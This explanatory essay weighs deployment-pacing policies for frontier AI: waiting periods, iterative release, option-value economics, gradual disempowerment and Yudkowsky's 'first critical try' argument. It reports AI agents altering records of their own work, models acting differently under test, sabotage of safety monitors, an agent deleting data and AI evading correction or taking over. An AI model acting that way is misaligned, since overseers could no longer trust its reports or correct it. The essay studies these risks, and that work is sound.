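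The wait also limits how fast the loop can run. If each model has to wait 90 days before it helps build the next, the loop can produce only about four successive models a year, however quickly the AI works. The limit is about six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. For now, a 14-day wait would barely slow a company that takes months to train each generation. It would begin to matter only if AI cut that time to a few weeks, which is the situation Amodei fears.

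### What a wait can reveal

A waiting period helps with faults that show up in ordinary use, provided someone is looking for them. Suppose employees run 1,000 monitored sessions a day with a new model on the work that the rule allows, and see no dangerous behavior. By the same calculation as for small trials of a chatbot, 14 days would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 4,700, and 90 days would rule out rates above 1 in 30,000. If the company then used the model for 100,000 research sessions a day, there could still be about three failures a day after the 90-day wait, compared with about twenty after the 14-day wait. Monitoring would therefore have to continue even after the longer wait.

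Outside experts also need time to do their reviews. METR and Redwood published their analysis 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and it covered a single week of agents' behavior. A similar review would fit into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. A longer wait also gives a company time to act on what it learns. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants companies to use the extra time to improve their operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and considers a slower pace worthwhile only if they do.

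Waiting helps much less if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A model that hides a harmful aim for 14 days may well be able to hide it for 90 days. In July the agents altered records of their own work, and a reviewer who relied on those records would have reached the wrong conclusion however long the review took. Studying the model's internal activity might help, but Amodei acknowledges that current methods are limited.

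The exception for safety work is hard to do without, because researchers need to study the new model and may want its help in finding faults. But safety work includes building the monitors and tests used to evaluate later models, so a model with harmful aims would have good reason to sabotage it. Some safety work also improves capability. For example, a better method of scoring a model's answers in training may make the model both more honest and more skilled. A company could therefore do a good deal of capability research under the exception unless someone outside the company checked its work.

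### Rivals, slow faults and regulatory capture

The most common objection to waiting is that competitors won't wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and in September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If one company made no progress for 90 days while an equal rival continued, the rival's time horizon would end up about 1.8 times as long. A real wait would set a company back less, since it blocks only one way of making progress, but leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

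Amodei wants to make the rule compulsory through legal duties like those in aviation and medicine. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single careless company could endanger the public. Meanwhile, Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it may last longer if progress is poor. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

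A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so two full 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if the companies made no other progress. He thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and wants to preserve it by controlling chip exports and limiting China's remote access to data centers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and considers the American position even stronger. Chinese competition is a stronger objection to a long or repeated wait than to a single 60-day wait.

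Other faults appear too slowly for any of these waiting periods to catch. Dependence on GPT-4o took months to develop, and a subtle flaw that a model introduces into its successor might show up only a generation later. Amodei would let the agency extend the wait, and he wants outside evaluators to work inside companies permanently, so they could keep looking for faults once the wait ended. But without some sign of trouble, the agency would have no reason to grant an extension. Making every wait much longer would catch more slow faults, but the model under study would fall far behind the newest ones. After nine months at the current pace, their time horizon would be 5.7 times as long.

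Critics also describe Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets regulators to write rules in its favor. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the phrase for the plan. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly expects the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI systems.

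Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people have long accused Anthropic of this. In the November essay he exempts smaller companies, opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. These terms weaken the charge considerably, since the burden would fall first on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but they don't remove it. A new company that caught up with the leaders would face the same rules without their staff or income. Le Pogam's question about who controls the regulator also remains open. An agency that can extend a wait without limit could stop a company for bad reasons.

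Other critics think the plan is too weak. Thezvi doubts that the required risk reports and audits would constrain a company that wanted to get around them, and finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Amodei replies that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They and Amodei disagree about what a company should do when the wait ends and nobody has found anything wrong. Under his plan, the company could then use the model to develop its successor, unless the agency extended the wait.

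## The case for learning from gradual deployment

The waiting period that Amodei proposes would let people study a model before its developer puts it to the riskiest use. OpenAI's main argument for releasing models gradually is that such study can't find every fault, because some appear only when many people use a system for things its developer never thought of. A company that holds a model back therefore takes longer to find those faults.

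Gradual deployment improves safety only if the early failures are small enough to recover from and people learn something from them that prevents larger ones.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposed a gradual path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI would deploy increasingly powerful systems and learn from running each one, to avoid situations in which people have "one shot to get it right". It said a gradual transition would also give governments time to write rules and let everyone work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI pointed out that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan without experience.

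Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained the assumption behind this. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. In that case, developers could learn little from today's systems about the world-changing one, and could only practice being careful. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the one before it, studying how people use the current one is the best way to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

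The argument is strong where testers don't know what to look for. No test team can try as many different things as hundreds of millions of users will. For example, OpenAI's tests did not catch the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but users complained about it right away.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that organizations already adopt technology this way, letting a system make important decisions only after it has worked reliably in less critical jobs. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis whose failings became clear only in real hospitals.

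This kind of selection would not screen out a system that behaves well in minor jobs because it is waiting for a more important one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine the inside of a model and better AI helps them detect deception. The evidence from the July 2026 break-in is mixed, since OpenAI's review system later flagged many of the dangerous actions but some agents had altered their records. Nobody has shown that detection will keep up as models improve.

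OpenAI gave its GPT-2 release as an example of the old approach, in which it was more cautious than the system's abilities warranted. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees and thinks the release was already iterative. He seems to be right, since OpenAI used the time between releases to study misuse. A staged release can offer both caution and learning, although OpenAI's account makes it sound as if a developer has to choose between them.

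OpenAI also states some limits to this approach. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI might deploy it only in a restricted setting or to trusted users, or release the model's outputs instead of the model itself. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits.

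The assumption of continuity is weakest for AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that such a system could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and its *Built for broad benefit* (2026) says that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. OpenAI also wants the world to be able to slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and alignment can keep up. That is sensible, because people learn from gradual releases only if they have time to absorb the lessons of one before the next arrives.

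### Giving society time to adapt

Learning from deployment also happens outside AI companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and said it must become central (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor borrowed a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. RAND (2026) describes it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and wants governments to make it the main goal of AI policy.

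Phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords, is one example. A model asked for a persuasive email usually lacks the context to determine whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the main defenses should be elsewhere, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and training for users. People developed these defenses over decades by learning from real attacks. They work whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight model that no one can recall.

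Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects on society. If they are right, there is time to adapt. But *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the same project, acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change. The slow spread of AI therefore protects jobs much better than it protects computer networks. A hospital may need years to reorganize its work around a new model, while a criminal can use the model the day it comes out.

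Access to AI does not create resilience by itself either. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had not patched most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The same later essay argues that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their advice could be wrong for some kinds of AI. They favor measures such as open model releases, which spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but they say these measures might also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. However, a government that changes course on open weights can only stop future releases, because it cannot recall weights that are already public.

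### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a precise account of when it is better to wait before doing something irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) began this work with the question of whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone.

Suppose a town could drain a marsh for farmland. The farms would earn 10 in the first decade. In the second decade they would either earn another 60 or, if the marsh turns out to have protected the town from floods, cost it 40. The chances are equal. If the town drains the marsh now, it can expect

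**10 + 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 20**

If the town waits a decade and learns nothing new, its expected gain is only the 10 from the second decade, so draining now looks better. But suppose scientists will know by then whether the marsh prevents floods. The town can then drain the marsh if that is safe and keep it otherwise, so the expected gain from waiting rises to 0.5 × 60 = 30 and waiting becomes the better choice.

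The ability to use the new information raised the value of waiting from 10 to 30. Economists call this difference of 20 the quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires an uncertain outcome, a decision that is at least partly irreversible, and a chance to learn more. If the town could refill the marsh at no cost, or if no study could settle the question, there would be no reason to delay.

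Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that this argument does not rule out irreversible actions. If the farms earned 25 in the first decade instead of 10, draining now would be worth 35 and would be better than waiting. Arrow and Fisher showed that people who ignore the chance of learning more will underestimate the value of waiting and be too quick to develop.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of slow adoption

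Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

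Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each quiet year makes one less likely. If μ₀ is the initial probability and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, the probability after *t* quiet years is

**μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))**

In their example, μ₀ is 20% and λ is 0.05, so if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

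A sector should switch to the new technology when

**gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck**

If a sector gets stuck with the new technology, its loss includes all the future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 50% chance of getting stuck, and yearly damage of one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. The sectors with the least to lose switch to the new technology first.

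They compare a new technology that improves by 2.6% a year with one that improves by 3.8%, when the old one improves by 2%. Putting their numbers into their formula gives the share of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should start very slowly and then speed up. Full adoption takes about 40 years for the technology that improves more slowly and almost 60 for the one that improves faster. The better technology spreads more slowly because they assume that damage grows along with the technology's abilities. With their discount rate of 4% a year, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually is equivalent to a single loss of about 71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, it is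 equivalent to 500. A short delay gives up little compared with the large gains to come.

The direction of this result is more useful than the number of decades. The gap between 71 and 500 is so large because 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate, and a different discount rate would change the gap greatly. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, so a faster-improving technology should spread faster there. Acemoglu and Lensman add that quick adoption might be best if rules could prevent misuse.

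Their result about companies depends less on the exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. The most harmful uses may even come first, if they are profitable. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. One remedy they propose is a regulatory sandbox, a form of staged release in which a government lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps the others out until the chance of disaster has fallen.

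### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognize many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. OpenAI assumes nearly the opposite in its case for iterative deployment, namely that much of the knowledge comes from use.

Fisher and Hanemann discussed this difference in the 1980s. An oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. When information comes only from development, the case for some development is stronger. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing any of it, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were like this.

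Developers can learn some things about an AI model in a laboratory and others only by deploying it. A developer can measure a model's hacking skill in an isolated laboratory, and releasing the model would add risk without adding much to that measurement. But no laboratory test could have shown how strongly people would object to losing GPT-4o after using it for more than a year.

Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development the learning requires. An exploratory well, for example, is much smaller than an oil field. Similarly, a developer looking for a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions needs a trial of about 300,000 sessions, not a full release.

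Here is a simple example of when a trial is worth its risk. Suppose a new AI system is good with probability 0.9, in which case it brings a gain of 10. Otherwise it is bad and causes a loss of 200. Deploying it fully is worth

**0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11**

It is better not to deploy it, even though it is probably good. Now suppose the developer can run a trial first. The trial delays the gain, which is then worth only 9, and detects a bad system with probability *q*, in time to prevent the loss. The trial is worth

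**0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 200 × (1 − q) = 8.1 − 20(1 − q)**

A trial is better than not deploying only if *q*, the share of bad systems it catches, is more than about 0.6. A trial that catches only half is worse than not deploying, because it leads the developer to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

So far the trial itself has been harmless. If a bad system causes the full loss during the trial with probability *r*, before anyone can stop it, the value becomes

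**8.1 − 20[r + (1 − r)(1 − q)]**

| Chance of detecting a bad system (q) | Chance of the full loss during the trial (r) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.9 |

In the last row, the trial is not worth running even though it detects every bad system that hasn't already caused the loss. When *q* is 0.9, the trial is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 0.34. False alarms matter much less here. A trial that has no risk of its own and catches 90% of bad systems is still worth about 2 even if it wrongly rejects half of the good ones.

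A developer usually can't improve *q* and *r* independently. Giving a system access to real email and real money teaches the developer more than a sealed test would, but it also lets the system do more damage. This is why it helps to have several stages. Suppose a narrow trial has a *q* of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.02, while a broad trial has a *q* of 0.9 and an *r* of 0.3. Alone, the narrow trial is worth −0.1 and the broad one 0.7. If the developer runs the narrow trial first and gives the broad one only to systems that pass, the pair is worth about 3.9, even if the extra delay reduces the gain from 9 to 8.

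That figure assumes that the broad trial catches bad systems that passed the narrow trial at the same rate as other bad systems. If those that passed behave well whenever people are watching, the broad trial may catch none of them. In that case it has no benefit, and the whole sequence is worth −1.0. Adding stages helps only if later stages can reveal faults that earlier ones could not.

The loss of 200 is also arbitrary. If a bad system would cause a loss of a million, a trial that is itself harmless would be worth running only if it missed fewer than about 1 in 12,000 bad systems, and no current test of an AI system can establish a miss rate that low.

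### "A Climb to Armageddon?"

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes conditions in which safety measures would do harm, although measures that make failure less likely usually look worthwhile. In its example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk to improve her grip when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to help her reach a height from which a fall would kill her.

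Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the results to be.
3. **Comparison.** If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
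4. **Common decency.** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to the highly implausible conclusion that we should not provide the safety measures. They ask which premise to give up. The argument doesn't apply to all precautions. For example, sterilizing surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later. But the argument does seem to apply to safety margins, staged release and rollback, because a developer that avoids small disasters can go on to build stronger systems.

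The paper considers three kinds of reply:

- *Optimism* rejects the first premise, on the grounds that safety may improve faster than danger grows.
- *Mitigation* rejects the second. Even if failure is certain, we can limit the damage, as a net would for the climber.
- *Holism* rejects the third, because it looks only at the first failure. We might learn from that failure, AI might do enough good to outweigh it, or a final catastrophe might be coming anyway, in which case we should at least prevent the smaller ones before it.

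Cappelen and colleagues raise the same difficulties for all three. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable they can be. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes be ahead, and the later this happens, the worse the result.

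The first premise is too strong. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of causing such a failure. The chance of at least one failure is then about 63% after 100 generations, and it approaches certainty as more follow. But if people learn enough from each generation to make the next one's risk a tenth lower, the total chance never exceeds 10%, however many generations follow. The point about perfection is a reason to doubt that the risk can keep falling like this, since each improvement may be harder than the last. It doesn't show that failure is certain, and people could also stop building stronger systems.

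How confident we can be that AI will fail also depends on what counts as failure. It is easy to believe that AI will one day cause an accident that kills 10,000 people, but much harder to be sure that it will cause Armageddon. Cappelen and colleagues themselves think complete confidence in that outcome would be unwarranted, because a superintelligent AI might ignore us.

The argument still has some force even if eventual failure is not certain. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a late one 1,000, and that the early failure would end the danger. A measure that postpones failure is then worthwhile only if it gives a better than 99% chance that no failure ever happens. Someone who merely doubts that failure is certain would still have to reject the measure.

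But an early failure would end the danger only if it changed what people did next. If developers carried on as before, the world would suffer both the early failure and the late one, for a total harm of 1,010. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if refusing chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. But a climber who falls starts again from the ground, while AI developers would still have their models, chips and methods after a disaster. Their next failure would be worse unless people had learned from the first. So the case against safety measures, like the case for gradual deployment, depends on people learning from failures.

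The paper identifies a real danger in measures that only hide a fault, which are like giving the climber chalk. If a developer trains a model to stop showing a bad tendency in tests, but the tendency remains, the model will go on to more important work with the fault intact. Measures that limit harm, such as narrow permissions and backups that an agent can't delete, are more like handles fixed to the cliff for a falling climber to grab. Cappelen and colleagues agree that such handles might be a great idea even if they helped her climb higher.

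### Reversible steps that lead to permanent dependence

During a gradual deployment, people might also take many steps that each look harmless and are easy to reverse, then find that they can no longer go back to where they started. The argument so far assumes that people see a failure and correct it, but no single release would reveal this problem.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole, without any AI system trying to seize power. They note that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labor has a strong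 reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content.

If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that gain from automation can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

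In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but lose influence over what the economy produces, and strong growth may hide the change. In the worse outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which people give up control through small, apparently sensible decisions until they can't remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse.

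Reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change. Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers and replaces 10 of them with AI each year. Each experienced caseworker can train one new person a year. If the AI had to be withdrawn, the office could run short-staffed for six months before its services collapsed.

| Caseworkers left | Time to reverse the latest cut | Time to return to 100 |
|---|---|---|
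| 90 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 80 | 7 weeks | 3 months |
| 70 | 7 weeks | 5 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 8 months |

Every cut in the table takes about two months or less to reverse, so reviewers who looked only at the latest cut would approve all four. But after the fourth cut, the office can no longer return to full strength before its services collapse, even though 60 of the original 100 people remain. Each cut adds to the time needed for correction, and after the fourth, that time exceeds the time available, so the condition for recovery is no longer met.

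*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply on the Alignment Forum, suggests that people could deal with these problems as they emerge, whereas the signs of an AI takeover or a coup might come too late. It also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that shared their aims might give them more effective control over their situation.

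The second point is right about many individual decisions. A patient who relies on a better diagnosis, for example, has more control over her health. But the point assumes that the AI is aligned and stays that way. If people later discover that it isn't, they will need to be able to take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at a given time from permanent disempowerment, in which people have also lost all realistic means of regaining influence.

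Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out how societies behave under pressure. It includes feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or their say in politics would organize, vote for restrictions and fight over them. Jedlička expects major social conflict before or during the spread of AI, perhaps because people expect very powerful AI rather than because it has arrived.

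People seem unlikely to lose control of their society without a serious fight, which makes a smooth decline less likely. But the resistance might come too late or fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken people's ability to organize, since workers who are easy to replace gain little by going on strike. Public pressure can also favor dependence on AI. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, people organized to bring it back. Jedlička himself includes attachment among the social forces that will shape AI's future.

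In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues still expect organizations to change slowly. Programming at Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the new code, is already an exception. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice a loss of skill, but it makes each year's loss smaller and easier to ignore.

A developer or a government can guard against this kind of dependence by limiting the total change rather than each step. If the benefits office always had to be able to return to full strength within six months, the cuts would stop at 70 caseworkers. If each cut only had to be reversible on its own, the staff could keep shrinking until the office could no longer recover.

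## The argument that some failures allow no second attempt

People can learn from a failed deployment only if they can still act on the lesson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that one failure will involve an AI system that can stop anyone from correcting it. The first critical try is the first time this could happen. If he is right, staged release and rollback can help people prepare for that try, but neither will help after such a failure.

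Few researchers who have responded to Yudkowsky deny that people could face a situation in which failure allows no second attempt. The main disagreement is about how much people can learn before then.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky returned to it on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It has roughly these steps:

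1. Someone will eventually build an AI system able to overpower humanity, unless everyone stops.
2. Developers can experiment safely only on systems that lack this ability.
3. A system that has the ability will differ from all of those in ways that affect how it behaves.
4. If it turns against people, nobody will be able to correct it or try again.
5. So the methods for making it safe must work the first time, although people have tested them only on systems unlike it.

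The first premise limits what a safety margin can do. A developer that stops short of dangerous capability protects people from its own models, but in 2022 Yudkowsky expected five more developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. By this reasoning, one company's margin only delays the danger.

He gives several reasons for the third premise. A more capable system can think of plans that weaker ones could not. It also has a real chance to take over, which no safe test can offer. Some faults may also appear late. One fault he expects is that an AI will behave well in order to deceive its developers. If this fault appears about midway through the sequence of faults, half of a superintelligent system's faults will appear after it, when developers can no longer take good behavior at face value. *Irretrievability* compares relying on good behavior in safe tests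 to lending people ten dollars to decide whom to trust with a billion, since a thief can tell which sum is worth stealing.

These premises can be true even if failure is very unlikely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* with a bottle of water. The first sip is a critical try because the water might contain a deadly poison, and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. But nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore depends on further claims about how hard alignment is. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful and useful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that current methods are not on course to achieve even that. He still expects that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

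### Viking 1: the update that prevented further updates

Yudkowsky's first example in *Irretrievability* is the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still working six years later. Nobody could visit it to make repairs, but engineers could send it new instructions by radio and replace any that caused trouble.

Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains how this arrangement failed. By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity. After a review by battery experts, engineers wrote a new charging program that would discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. They sent it on 19 November, and the lander did not transmit when it should have. The team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. About a week later,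 they realized the new program had overwritten the data that kept the antenna pointed at Earth.

One of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to this antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander was unlikely to receive a correction.

The engineers had prepared for losing the second receiver too. Since January 1982 the lander had carried a program that would make it transmit automatically if it received nothing from Earth for about two months. But the backup used the same antenna and the same pointing data. Nobody detected an automatic transmission that was due in February 1983.

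Mistakes and slow equipment also hampered the rescue. Engineers used a simulation to work out where the antenna might be pointing, then sent commands at high power in case some got through. On 9 December they discovered that three earlier attempts had been useless because they had left out a required sequence. Ground staff could load only 24 commands at a time by hand, so the team had to write new software before it could try longer sequences. The team ended its attempts to rescue the mission, which was supposed to last until 1994, in March 1983, although JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would listen once more in May.

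Yudkowsky gets two details wrong, though neither affects his point. He writes that the antenna lost contact with the orbiter, but the orbiter had been off since August 1980. He also dates the update to 11 November, which is when NASA says the lander stopped operating. Mudgway dates the update to 19 November. The overwritten data probably caused the loss of contact, but the engineers also considered whether the lander's computer had shut down or its antenna had stuck.

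The first receiver's failure had already used up much of the lander's safety margin. The lander still sent pictures and weather reports, and a list of its working functions would have been almost unchanged, but from then on an error in one small part of its memory could end the mission.

Rollback needs a working connection to the system, which the fault itself may break. PocketOS nearly lost its data permanently in a similar way, because its cloud provider kept the backups on the same volume that the AI agent deleted. A company takes the same risk if it lets a model manage the accounts, servers and monitoring needed to shut that model down.

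Engineers can reduce this risk by making the old settings return automatically unless someone confirms that the new ones work. Viking's backup was similar, but it only restarted the transmitter. If it had also restored the old pointing data after two months of silence, the lander might have pointed its antenna at Earth again by itself.

AI is in one respect a harder case than the lander, which was not trying to avoid correction. An AI system with harmful aims might look for exactly this kind of weak point. Viking shows how a means of correction can fail, but NASA went on to build other landers, so the example gives no evidence that an AI failure would leave nobody to try again, which Yudkowsky's argument also needs.

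### Two claims that the debate confuses

Yudkowsky's argument combines two claims:

- **No repeat.** People cannot recover from the decisive failure and try again.
- **Too little transfer.** What people learn from earlier, safer systems will not be enough to prevent it.

The claim that a failure would allow no second attempt and the claim that earlier lessons don't transfer are each much less worrying without the other. The astronauts on the first moon landing had no second attempt if it failed, but it succeeded because, as Carlsmith says, engineers had practiced in safer conditions that were similar enough. If earlier lessons don't transfer but people can try again, they can build something, watch it break and fix it, as in ordinary engineering.

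Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, replied to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try and that a takeover could look like an abrupt coup with little chance to resist. But he accused Yudkowsky of often moving from the claim about the first critical try to the idea that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments. Christiano expects people to learn a lot beforehand, for example by studying small-scale versions of alignment failures.

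Christiano worries that companies may not have to use what they learn. They can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem not much harder.

In *Irretrievability* Yudkowsky denied ever having said that people should learn nothing from earlier AIs. Commenters then argued over whether Christiano and others had misrepresented him. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, thought that they had, to varying degrees. One commenter argued that the question had always been whether people would learn enough. If someone asks whether a month's painting sales will cover the rent, saying that paintings bring in money doesn't answer the question. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, agreed that the disagreement was about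 how much people would learn and said that the post did nothing to settle it.

Greenblatt seems right about this. Yudkowsky's example of space probes shows that careful testing can fall short even when engineers understand the physics, but it does not show how much of what developers learn from one AI model holds for the next.

Another commenter objected to the first claim, saying that every extinction is irreversible, so calling AI a problem with only one attempt seemed to add nothing. Someone replied that an approaching asteroid sets a deadline, but if a mission to deflect it fails and time remains, people can launch another. An attempt to build a superintelligent AI, however, can itself prevent any later attempt. It also makes sense to start early against an asteroid, but to put off a critical attempt at superintelligent AI for as long as the delay still teaches people something.

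Sam Marks and Daniel Kokotajlo, two other AI safety researchers, also set out their views in the comments. The table gives the main positions:

| | Is the decisive failure final? | Will earlier experience teach too little? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | No, but companies may not act on it |
| Carlsmith | Yes, if AIs ever gain the power to take over, which people may be able to prevent in some cases | Treats this as a separate question |
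| Marks | Yes, with some risk of it at each new level of capability | No, preparation can lower the risk substantially |
| Greenblatt | Yes, though several different moments could count as the first critical try | Unsettled |
| Kokotajlo | Yes, and there will probably be several such moments | Probably, if companies keep racing |

### How much carries over from weaker systems

Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out that "first" is a matter of degree. Sending a new crew to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is much less of a first attempt than sending a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere.

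He thinks the critical AI system will be closer to the second case. Developers usually change many things at once between models. Unlike a rocket, the system may also be able to tell a test from the real job of running a company's research. Even a system that isn't trying to deceive anyone might change its mind after thousands of copies have spent weeks discussing new ideas with each other.

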